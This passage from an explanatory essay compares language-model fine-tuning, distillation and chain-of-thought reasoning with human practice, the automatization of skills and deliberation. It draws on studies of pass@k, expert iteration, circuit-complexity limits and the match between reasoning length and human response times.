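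The model's curve partly matches Newell and Rosenbloom's, though a close match would be surprising because theirs plots time and the model's plots success. Far beyond $C_{\text{mid}}$, the remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks roughly as $(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B$, which is a power law. The curves differ at the start, when the model improves slowly and people improve fastest. Heathcote's warning about averages also applies here, since a smooth success rate over thousands of problems could hide a sudden jump on each one. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues in which there were such jumps on some problems and complete failure on others.

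Khatri and colleagues also found that some changes to the training recipe raise the highest performance a model can reach, while many others only help it approach that limit faster. So more training can't always substitute for a better method, just as more hours of practice can't always do so for a student.

Shen and colleagues trained chess models with 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and found that the starting point mattered a lot. Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and ranking the models by loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by final success (an absolute correlation of 0.93 to 0.99). Models that had seen more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning (a correlation of 0.84). The researchers found a similar pattern in mathematics, using a language model with a billion weights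 at 14 stages of its pretraining.

The best share of computation to give reinforcement learning also grew with the budget. For a chess model with 20 million weights, it rose from 5% on small budgets to 32% on large ones. By analogy, a novice with little time should apparently spend nearly all of it reading, and only someone who has read a lot should spend a third of their time on exercises.

### Does practice add ability?

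The textbook comparison left open whether practice gives a model new abilities or only better access to old ones. Researchers try to settle this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

In practice nobody knows *p*, so researchers take *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of *k* would include one of them:

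$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For the prime-number problem, with two correct attempts out of eight, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@*k* at large *k*. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and that after training it always solves A and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 16% to 50%, but its average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

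Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared several open models before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as *k* grew. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at *k* = 128. A smaller base model and its trained version each had 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME. The base model solved 23 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose solutions it could already find.

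With so many attempts, though, lucky guesses become a serious problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues read the working on the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution for most of them. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its answer was right and a checking model accepted its reasoning. On this stricter measure, the trained model they studied kept its lead on AIME problems even at large *k*.

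Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on another model's written solutions, and it did solve problems that the base model could not. This result fits the usual comparison poorly, because the model gained the new ability through imitation rather than practice.

Researchers at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) that the models in such studies hadn't practised for long enough. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. Its pass@1 rose by about 15 percentage points in mathematics and about 55 on the logic puzzles. The starting model failed on some kinds of puzzle however many attempts it had, while the trained model usually succeeded on them. The gains at large *k* were biggest where the starting model was weakest, and in mathematics, where it was already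 strong, they were sometimes zero or negative.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Yue and colleagues mostly tested subjects that are common in pretraining text, while the clearest successes in *ProRL* were on unusual puzzles. The starting model may also have failed some puzzles partly because it formatted its answers incorrectly. Learning the right format would still be useful, but few people would call that a new way of reasoning.

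Shen and colleagues chose chess because it let them control everything their models saw, whereas nobody can search all the text that went into a commercial model to see what it had already learned. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to a billion weights, on up to 54 billion tokens of human games from a chess website, with four tokens for each move. After supervised fine-tuning, the models practised on 156,000 puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right. The researchers tested them on a separate set of 1,480 puzzles at five levels of difficulty.

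Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning steadily raised pass@1. For the three largest of the four model sizes they tested this way, pass@16 barely moved and sometimes fell, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But Shen and colleagues also compared the probability of each legal move before and after training. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, and sometimes raised the probability of a wrong move. These good and bad changes partly cancelled out, so pass@16 can stay flat even when the model has learned something new.

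The models' written reasoning also improved in some ways. They considered more and better candidate moves, but they did not look further ahead and still had trouble with continuations of more than five moves.

A model can still play a move that has a probability below 5%. Reinforcement learning can reward only the moves the model tries, and a move with a probability of 1% has about an 8% chance of appearing at least once in eight attempts. So reinforcement learning does seem to draw out abilities the model already has, at least for single moves.

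A model that sometimes gets each step of a problem right may still almost never solve the whole problem. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 170,000 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will solve this one 35% of the time. Shen and colleagues describe work by Yuan and colleagues (2025), who argue that reinforcement learning combines skills from pretraining into new ones in roughly this way.

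All of this is compatible with comparing fine-tuning to practice. A basketball player who goes from making 30% of free throws to making 90% has also only become more reliable at something they could already do, and most people would say the player had improved. The dispute matters more for how far training can extend a model's abilities.

### Same pretraining, more exercises

OpenAI's published pretraining losses give a rough idea of how much fine-tuning has contributed to commercial models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. If a company's models become more capable while the loss stays level, something other than pretraining must be responsible.

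According to thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, there was little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. On this reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time seems to have come from fine-tuning and the switch to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was larger.

Kaplan's reply to OpenAI set losses beside Anthropic's own index of overall capability. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the figures for GPT-4o and o1, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an AI-written news summary, lists others:

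| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

In Karpathy's textbook analogy, GPT-4o and o1 had done the same reading, but o1 had done many more exercises. GPT-4.5 had read more than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

Training on exercises may not explain all of the improvement. Both o1 and o3 are reasoning models, so their scores reflect both a training stage and the reasoning they do when answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* makes a similar point about the whole field, where heavier reinforcement learning, more computation when answering and written reasoning all arrived within a few months. Anthropic's models allow a slightly cleaner comparison. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, according to oaoage, but scored 130, 133 and 140. Only 3.7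 had a thinking mode, so the small rise from 130 to 133 can't have come from one.

Then pretraining began to improve quickly again. According to thezvi, this started with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation group METR, put the change in February 2026, using 13 OpenAI models and leaving the newest internal one out of the fit. The earlier rate of 0.022 a year may even overstate progress after GPT-4. It implies a fall of about 0.07 between late 2022 and early 2026, but the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was about 0.08.

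The flat stretch may be partly an effect of how OpenAI measured it. GPT-4o split text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and thezvi mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for this. If the new tokens were 10% longer, a loss of 0.90 per new token would equal about 0.82 per old token, so GPT-4o could have been clearly better at prediction without scoring better. The set of test code is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement, which thezvi doubts but doesn't rule out.

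It is also hard to judge how much of the avoidable error any fall in the loss removes. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, notes that the lowest possible loss on this code is unknown. Some of the code must be unpredictable, because programmers choose names and comments freely. The fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would have removed nearly half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss were 0.6, but about 16% if it were close to zero.

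Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, so a test on code exaggerates their progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence against this. He measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on code, web text and a mixture of other material. He then predicted each finished model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index from its base model's perplexity and its release date. The choice of text made little difference to his results.

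At a fixed perplexity, the predicted score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the trend came from something other than a better base model (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). This share includes the effect of longer thinking as well as fine-tuning, because the release date stands in for everything that improved over time. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models. If the flat stretch is real, the share looks much higher than half for OpenAI's models between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

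### The two students

In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever treated fine-tuning as practice but worried about what kind of practice it was. He described two students who take up competitive programming. One wants to be the best, practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the top competitors. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student but more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more. He thought this might explain why models did so well on tests but made silly mistakes in ordinary work, such as fixing one bug by bringing back another.

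Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, and Sutskever answered that such people have "it". So the comparison identifies something models seemed to lack without explaining it. It also doesn't show that reinforcement learning is unlike human practice, since the first student is human too. Ericsson himself had found that the gains from practice can be narrow. In 1980 he, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported on a student who practised remembering strings of digits for over 230 hours and went from 7 digits to 79, but could remember only about six letters.

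Experiments on how well models transfer what they practise have had mixed results. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Before this training, the model solved 11.5% of the changed games. Reinforcement learning raised that to 15.0%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. By contrast, reading the solutions to familiar problems did not make Sweller's students worse at unfamiliar ones.

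Epoch AI found a possible case of practice that didn't carry over. Its analysis shows that AI progress sped up around when reasoning models arrived, but not on an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working under such limits.

Mathematics is the best case for the first student, who did all the exercises. Early reasoning models were trained heavily on contest problems with checkable answers, and OpenAI's models have since settled open research questions. But they did this after the pretraining loss had fallen to about 0.76, so by then they had also had much more pretraining, which corresponds to the student's reading.

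## Does practice make deliberation automatic in models?

Young children add 4 and 3 by counting, and after enough practice they know the answer without counting. If fine-tuning works like practice, a model that has solved many problems with a chain of thought should eventually be able to answer them immediately. Developers can train a model to do this for some tasks, though what it learns may differ from what the child learns.

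### How people come to skip the steps

Fitts and Posner's three phases describe the stages by which a skill becomes automatic but don't explain what causes the change. Anderson (1982), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, proposed a mechanism called knowledge compilation. On his account, a beginner starts with facts about the skill and must keep them in mind while working out how to apply them. Compilation turns the facts into rules of the form "if this is the goal, do that", which the person can follow without recalling the facts.

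His example is dialling a telephone number. At first a person uses two general rules, one for dialling the first digit and one for dialling whichever digit comes next. Compilation changes these rules in two ways. Composition merges consecutive steps, so that a single rule dials two digits. Proceduralization then writes the specific digits into the rule. The end result is one rule: if the goal is to dial Mary's number, dial 432-2815. Unlike the original rules, it works only for Mary's number. Some people can even still dial a number after they have forgotten it.

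If every pair of steps merges each time, an eight-step task takes four steps on the next attempt, then two, then one. More generally, Anderson expects *N* steps to shrink to about $Na^n$ after *n* rounds of merging, where *a* is 1/2 if every pair merges and larger if only some do. Working memory limits this process because a person can't use a merged rule if its conditions are too long to keep in mind.

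Anderson also recorded a student learning to use a geometry postulate about triangles with two matching sides and a matching angle between them. On the first problem, the student reread the postulate aloud and matched it to the diagram piece by piece, with long pauses. After four more problems, the student saw "right off the top of my head" that it applied.

Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, offered a quite different explanation, in which neither calculating nor remembering gets any faster. Each time people solve a problem, they store a separate memory of the solution. When they next meet the problem, the calculation races against all the stored memories, and whichever finishes first provides the answer. Suppose the calculation always takes the same time and each memory has a 10% chance of coming back sooner. With *N* memories, the chance that memory wins is

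$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^N$$

which is 10% with one memory, 81% with 16 and 97% with 32. (The formula has the same form as pass@k, since one success is enough in both cases.) Logan's own simulations let all the times vary. After a problem had come up 16 times, memory won 90% of the races if a single retrieval took 400 milliseconds on average, and 68% if it took 500.

New problems help to separate the two ideas, because a merged rule that works for any number would help with them and a stored answer would not. In *Bending the Power Law*, Rickard (1997) had people practise an invented operation. To work out 4 # 17, they subtracted 4 from 17 to get 13, added 1 to get 14, and added 17 to get 31. By about the 60th time they saw each problem, they had switched completely to remembering the answer, and their learning was highly specific to the problems they had practised. In *Ability to Consolidate Instances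 as a Proxy*, children got faster over 20 repetitions of a task, then slowed down a lot when the items changed, though not quite to their original speed.

So Logan seems to be right that much of this learning consists of remembering answers. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, also describe people moving from rules to remembered examples. The race is more doubtful, because Rickard's results fit better with people choosing either to calculate or to remember at the start of each problem. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* argues that people may still solve the very simplest sums by counting rather than remembering, and do it so automatically that they don't notice.

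### Expert iteration

The clearest machine version of this process comes from board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, built a program to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with a line of stones. One part of the program is a neural network that looks at a position and gives a probability for each move in a single forward pass. The other part is a tree search, which tries out 10,000 simulated games before each move and spends more of them on moves that are doing well. The two parts improve each other in a loop called expert iteration:

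1. The network plays against itself to produce a collection of positions.
2. The search studies each position and usually finds better moves than the network would have.
3. The network trains to predict what the search found.
4. The search uses the improved network to decide which moves to look at first, and the loop starts again.

In step 3, the network learns how the search divided up its simulations. If the search gave 6,000 of its 10,000 simulations to one move, 3,000 to a second and 1,000 to a third (invented figures), the network should give them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The loss for a position *s* is

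$$-\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)} \ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that tried move *a*, $n(s)$ is the total, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the network's probability for the move. A network trained only on the search's final choice was about as good at predicting that choice but played worse. It had never learned which of the other moves were nearly as good.

In step 4, the search adds a bonus to its score for each move:

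$$\frac{100 \times \pi(a \mid s)}{n(s,a) + 1}$$

A move to which the network gives a probability of 0.5 starts with a bonus of 50. The bonus falls to 0.5 after 99 simulations of that move and to 0.05 after 999. The network therefore strongly influences where the search begins, but the simulated games can outweigh it.

Anthony and colleagues first tested the two halves of the loop using a search with no network to guide it. The network learned to play about as well as the search it had copied, winning 87 of 162 games against it without looking ahead. When the search then used the network as a guide, it beat the unguided version in 97% of games. Doubling the number of simulations had raised the win rate to only 56%, so in this case better intuition improved play far more than longer deliberation. After running the full loop, starting with no knowledge of strategy, the program beat MoHex 1.0,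 a former champion program.

*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that DeepMind's AlphaZero uses a similar loop. The system's network learns to predict the moves its search selects and who will win. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi.

Anthony and colleagues compare the network to System 1 and the search to System 2. They argue that people learn games the same way, since studying positions in depth improves a player's intuition, and better intuition makes later study more productive. Their comparison is better than most because they separate training from use and explain how each affects the other. The network handles positions it has never seen, so it can't just be storing answers, as memory does in Logan's theory.

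One difference is that the network learns only the search's conclusions, while a program that people wrote does the searching. The method also relies on simulated games that always end with a clear winner, but most questions people ask a language model have no equally clear result.

### Taking the steps out of language models

In a language model, the chain of thought can take the place of the search. An early example is STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022. A model writes out its reasoning for a set of questions, and when it gets one wrong, it tries again with the correct answer provided. The model is then trained only on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and the process repeats. This makes the model better at writing steps, but it still has to write them. To make deliberation automatic, a method has to train the model to answer without the steps.

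In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 2 model to answer without deliberating, which they compared to a commuter's new route to work gradually becoming automatic. For most tasks, the model first answered each practice question several times using a slow method. The researchers kept the most common answer, dropped questions with no majority and threw away the intermediate text. They then trained the same model to give the answers directly. They did not need to know the right answers at any stage.

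In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber removed the steps gradually. In their example, 12 × 34, the model first learns to write 48 + 360 and then 408. (It writes the digits of each number in reverse, which makes them easier to predict.) Training then removes the working one token at a time, from the start, until only the answer is left after six rounds. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed tokens twice as fast or started from the end of the working. An older method, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained one network to imitate the internal activity of another that wrote out its steps. With the small model GPT-2, that method reached only 10% accuracy on products of five-digit numbers, compared with 95% for gradual removal.

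| Task | Model | No steps | Written steps | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | Llama 2 70B | 30% | 45% | 98% |
| Tracking coin flips | Llama 2 70B | 56% | 77% | 76% |
| Agreeing with people on which reply is better | Llama 2 70B | 32% | 49% | 58% |
| School maths problems | Llama 2 70B | 8% | 53% | 7% |
| School maths problems | Mistral 7B | 38% | 68% | 51% |
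| Multiplying nine-digit numbers | GPT-2 Small | 0% | 100% | 99% |

The first four rows come from Yu and colleagues, and the last two come from Deng and colleagues. In the Deng study, the models without steps had also trained on questions and answers.

The most striking result, on joining last letters, is weaker evidence than it looks, because more than half of the improvement didn't require deliberation. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on the most common of its own quick answers instead, its accuracy still rose from 30% to 69.5%. The same test gave no improvement on the coin-flip task, which suggests that the model did learn something from the slow method there, although it still wrote about 50 tokens per reply, so its answers were not strictly immediate. The judging task provides the most convincing evidence. The slow method used about 2,100 tokens to compare two replies, while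 the distilled model used four and agreed with people more often.

Yu and colleagues compare the failure on school maths to tasks that people can't do without deliberating. Another possible cause is that 43% of the answers kept after the vote were wrong. Deng and colleagues had more success on the same kind of problem, but they trained on about 378,000 problems, compared with about 7,500 for Yu and colleagues. A fairer comparison is within Deng and colleagues' experiment, where gradually removing the steps closed a little under half of the gap between answering without steps and answering with them.

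Memory can't explain GPT-2's success at multiplication. There are about 8.1 × 10¹⁷ ways to pair two nine-digit numbers, and GPT-2 trained on 808,000 of them, or about one in a trillion. It couldn't have remembered the answers to nearly all the test problems, so it must have learned to do the calculation in its layers. This is closer to Anderson's composition than to Logan's stored answers, and it is much more general than what Rickard's subjects learned.

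The model could also absorb only some of its steps when the problems were harder. With 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 couldn't drop all of its steps, but it got over 70% right at four times the speed when it kept some of them. Anderson expects people to reach a limit too, because of working memory. The model's limit probably comes from its fixed number of layers.

These experiments used models that are now very old. Later methods also move written steps into latent reasoning, and a model trained with reinforcement learning might start leaving out steps without anyone removing them.

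### Four stages of competence

In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) looked for this in models from Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepSeek. They compared training to a popular four-stage account of learning. In that account, a learner is first bad at something without realising it, then bad at it and knows it, then good at it with effort, and finally good at it without having to think, which is called unconscious competence.

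Singh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on questions about three less common programming languages, school maths, and common sense and logic. The reward depended only on the final answer. At first the models wrote longer reasoning without getting more answers right. Then accuracy rose along with length. Finally, length peaked and fell while accuracy stayed high. When the researchers turned reasoning off after training, the models kept their accuracy. They concluded that reasoning had worked like scaffolding, which a model needs while it learns a task but not afterwards.

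However, the written reasoning got worse as the answers got better. Reasoning counted as correct only if it contained no false statements and skipped no steps. Anderson would expect skipped steps from a learner who has begun to merge them, but not false statements, and the combined measure doesn't show how much of the decline came from each. Performance on the other kinds of task also began to fall once the reasoning started to shrink, and it kept falling with more training. We wouldn't expect a person who gets good at maths problems to get worse at common-sense questions as a result.

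Singh and colleagues acknowledge that shorter reasoning doesn't prove that a model has internalised a task as a person would, and that the stages are their interpretation. They didn't measure whether a model could judge its own performance, which is the only difference between the first two stages. With reasoning turned off, a model may still work through the problem in its reply, as Lei and colleagues found in other models. Group-relative policy optimisation, one of the three training methods used, can itself favour short correct answers because it divides each attempt's advantage by the number of tokens.

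There is a theoretical reason to expect the rise and fall, though. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, define thinking as an action that earns no reward and changes nothing in the outside world. It delays the reward by a step, so in their model it pays only if

$$\gamma \times V_{\text{after thinking}} > V_{\text{acting now}}$$

Here *V* is the expected reward and γ, a number below 1, is the discount for each step of delay. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent can expect a reward of 0.8 if it thinks for one step first, or 0.5 if it acts at once. After the discount, thinking is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the agent should think. If practice raises the value of acting at once to 0.75, the agent should act without thinking first.

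Hanna and Corrado describe an agent on a row of ten squares, with a goal at the right-hand end. The agent always walks away from the goal in one internal state and walks towards it in the other. Switching between the states counts as thinking. After one round of learning, the agent switches to the better state and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it goes straight to the goal from nearby squares but still switches first when it is far away. After ten rounds, it never switches. They also prove that the best possible agent in their model never thinks, because it already has the right action for every situation.

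This makes it more plausible that a machine could go through something like Singh and colleagues' last two stages. But the proof assumes that each step of thinking carries a penalty and that the agent can store the best action for every situation. GPT-2's trouble with 11-digit numbers suggests that for some problems a language model will always need to write down some of its steps.

### Learning in the opposite order

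When people learn a skill from a teacher, such as long multiplication, they usually start with explicit steps and become fast later. A language model does roughly the reverse. Pretraining lets it answer immediately, with varying quality, and reinforcement learning later trains it to write out useful steps. Distillation can then use the results of those steps to improve its immediate answers. Only distillation follows the order that Anderson and Logan describe.

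Hanna and Corrado's argument helps to explain why the order is reversed. Thinking is useful only if it leads the agent to something it can already do that works better than its immediate response. The agent on the squares learned to switch states because one of them already contained the right behaviour. A language model with random weights has no useful behaviour to switch to, so a longer string of random tokens wouldn't get it any closer to an answer. After pretraining, it has many partly useful ways of continuing a problem, and a chain of thought can lead it to a better one.

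The reversal is only partial. Yu and colleagues point out that pretraining text contains plenty of written reasoning, so a base model learns to continue worked solutions while learning to give quick answers. People also don't always start with explicit steps, and when they don't, their learning is closer to pretraining. Logan cites strong evidence that people learn a great deal without meaning to, and the nurses who could spot infections in newborns had picked up some cues they couldn't at first explain.

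The order of learning also affects what a learner can fall back on. Logan notes that adults who know their sums by heart can still add by counting, because they learned by counting first. A base model that answers quickly may have no slow method to fall back on. By the last round of Deng and colleagues' training, the model practises only the answer, which is a bit like being able to dial a phone number without being able to say it.

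In Logan's theory, people also get this kind of learning without anyone arranging it, because paying attention to a problem is enough to store a memory of it. An ordinary deployed model keeps nothing from its deliberations unless a developer trains it again or puts the saved text back into its prompt.

Yu and colleagues hope that distillation could become part of a continuous training loop, in which a model makes more and more tasks automatic and uses chains of thought only for those it can't yet do. Anderson gives a reason to be careful. He imagines telling a gullible child, "If you want something, then you can assume it has happened." A child who remembers this as a fact will soon find it false and ignore it, but one who had turned it directly into a rule of behaviour would never try to get anything again. Anderson thinks this is why people take in new knowledge as facts first and turn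 it into rules only after using it.

Distillation trains answers directly into the model's weights, so any checking has to happen before training. On the last-letter task, the distilled model got 98% right when Yu and colleagues first checked the answers by majority vote, and 87.5% when they skipped the vote.

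## Is a chain of thought a form of deliberation?

Even after distillation, GPT-2 had to write out some of its steps to multiply 11-digit numbers. There are mathematical reasons to expect limits like this, and they support comparing a chain of thought to deliberation in one respect, since both make it possible to take many steps in order. Whether models deliberate the way people do is a separate question that depends on which problems are hard for them, when a chain of thought helps and why they stop.

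### Following a ball under five cups

Suppose someone hides a ball under the second of five identical cups in a row. They swap the cups in positions 2 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 1 and 4, and finally 4 and 5. The ball moves to position 3, then to 5, stays there during the third swap, and ends at 4. Each update is simple, but it depends on where the ball was before.

If a model writes down the ball's position after every swap, it has to make only one update at a time. To answer immediately, it has to process the whole list of swaps in a fixed number of layers. It could save layers by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Each round halves the list, so 1,024 swaps would take 10 rounds and about a million would take 20. But a long enough list would still need more rounds than the model's layers could carry out.

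Theorists describe the issue using two classes of problems, $\text{TC}^0$ and $\text{NC}^1$. A problem is in $\text{TC}^0$ if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it for inputs of any length, with the number of components growing no faster than some power of that length. A problem is in $\text{NC}^1$ if simple circuits can solve it when the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as it does in the pairing method. Theorists widely believe that $\text{NC}^1$ is the larger class, but no one has proved it.

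Liu and Lee (2026) proved in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* that with five or more cups, deciding whether every cup is back where it started is as hard as any problem in $\text{NC}^1$. Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, can only solve problems in $\text{TC}^0$ when they answer immediately. So if the two classes differ, no transformer can solve this problem immediately for shuffles of every length. Five is the threshold because shuffles of four or fewer cups break down into simpler counting problems. With two cups, for example, it only matters whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

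We can conclude little from this about short shuffles. A model with 96 layers could in principle use the pairing method on a very large number of swaps, if training produced the right weights.

Liu and Lee also tested models on videos in which three cups or cards were swapped five times. All existing models did about as well as guessing, including Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 34%. The theorem doesn't explain this, because three cups are below its threshold and most models failed even after one swap. Gemini often wrote out a plausible series of moves that hadn't happened, so its errors came more from perception than from reasoning. After Liu and Lee fine-tuned an open model, Molmo2, to write out the path of the object it was following, Molmo2 scored over 90%.

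People follow the cups with hardly any conscious effort. So a problem can require many sequential steps without requiring what psychologists call deliberation, and a model may need a chain of thought for something a person does just by watching.

### How many steps are enough?

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of steps it writes. The central result is that *t* written steps are enough to carry out *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. If the input has *n* tokens, this gives four cases:

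| Written steps | For *n* = 1,000 | What the model can do | What it still can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in $\text{TC}^0$ | Follow five cups through a shuffle of any length |
| About log *n* | 10 | At most, problems that need very little memory | Decide whether one-way links connect two points in any network |
| Proportional to *n* | 1,000 | Follow the cups, or any process with a fixed number of states | Problems that need much more memory than the input takes up |
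| Any power of *n* | 1,000,000 for *n*² | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time | Anything harder |

The first two entries in the last column depend on unproved conjectures. The results in the third and fourth rows require a slightly modified transformer with idealised attention, in which each part of the network attends equally to some tokens and completely ignores the rest. Numerical precision must also increase slowly with length. The proofs show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not produce them, as Sutskever discovered with parity.

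Feng, Zhang and colleagues obtained a similar result for school mathematics in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023). One task was to evaluate expressions in which every result is replaced by its remainder after division by a prime number. With the prime 11, for example, 7 × (6 + 8) becomes 7 × 3 and then 10. If the two classes do differ, then for any fixed number of layers, and any limit on the network's width that grows as a power of the input's length, some expressions are too long for the model to answer immediately without mistakes. But five layers of constant width are enough for expressions of any length if the model writes out one simplification at a time. The same is true of solving sets of linear equations, except that four layers are enough.

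The difficulty is how much of the work must be done in order, since the total amount of arithmetic is modest. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, small transformers that answered immediately were mostly below 60% accuracy, while those that wrote out steps learned the tasks and handled longer inputs than they had trained on. Larger models have had the same difficulty. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites the finding that Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming model, became two to three times less likely to write a correct program with each extra operation in a chain.

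### The cost of thinking

People spend longer on harder problems. In *Study of EEG characteristics while solving scientific problems with different mental effort*, students spent about 35 seconds on each complex science problem and 9 seconds on each simple one, and they rated the complex ones as more than twice as effortful. If a chain of thought is like deliberation, reasoning models should write more on the problems that take people longer.

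Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT tested this in 2025. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they gave people and reasoning models the same problems. They timed the people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's speed depends on the hardware. The problems were of seven kinds: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judging whether statements are consistent, working out relations between things, intuitive judgements about causes, and the ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids.

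*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had an average correlation of 0.57 with people's response times within each kind of problem, and a correlation of 0.97 across the seven kinds. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and ARC took the most of both. The 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from only seven averages. The 0.57 is better evidence, and it means that token counts account for roughly a third of the variation in people's times on problems of the same kind.

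Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found a similar match when people and models had to infer a likely explanation. The form of such a problem gives little clue to its difficulty, so a model can't easily match people just by writing more when a problem looks complicated. People and models also tended to make similar errors.

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that the extra tokens may not help the model solve the problems. On six of the seven tasks, they varied how much OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote, in one condition removing its reasoning completely. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. The model also wrote about as much for two-digit additions as for one-digit ones, although two-digit additions take people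 longer. Vankov and colleagues suspect that training data pairs harder problems with longer demonstrations, and that models have simply learned to copy this pattern.

Hu and Wang replied with tests on two sizes of the same model. Raising the effort setting barely changed the amount of reasoning on arithmetic, so they think the setting is an upper limit and that training has already fixed how the model divides its effort. They then compared easier sums with harder ones, such as adding two numbers versus three, and the model wrote more for the harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying a digit reliably slows people down when a sum is written in digits but not when it is written in words, and the larger model showed the same pattern. A model probably wouldn't pick this up just by learning that hard problems get long answers.

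Hu and Wang also cite an experiment that counts against the copying explanation. When smaller models learned to reason by imitating larger models' written reasoning, the average correlation with people's times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. If the match came from copying long demonstrations, imitation should have preserved it better.

So reinforcement learning probably does teach models to write more where people take longer. But Vankov and colleagues have a good point about the condition with no reasoning. The problems may have been easy enough for the model to answer immediately, in which case it was reasoning out of habit. A person who had to answer the harder ones in half a second would do much worse. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that people and models solve the problems in the same way.

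### Extra effort on unexpected pairings

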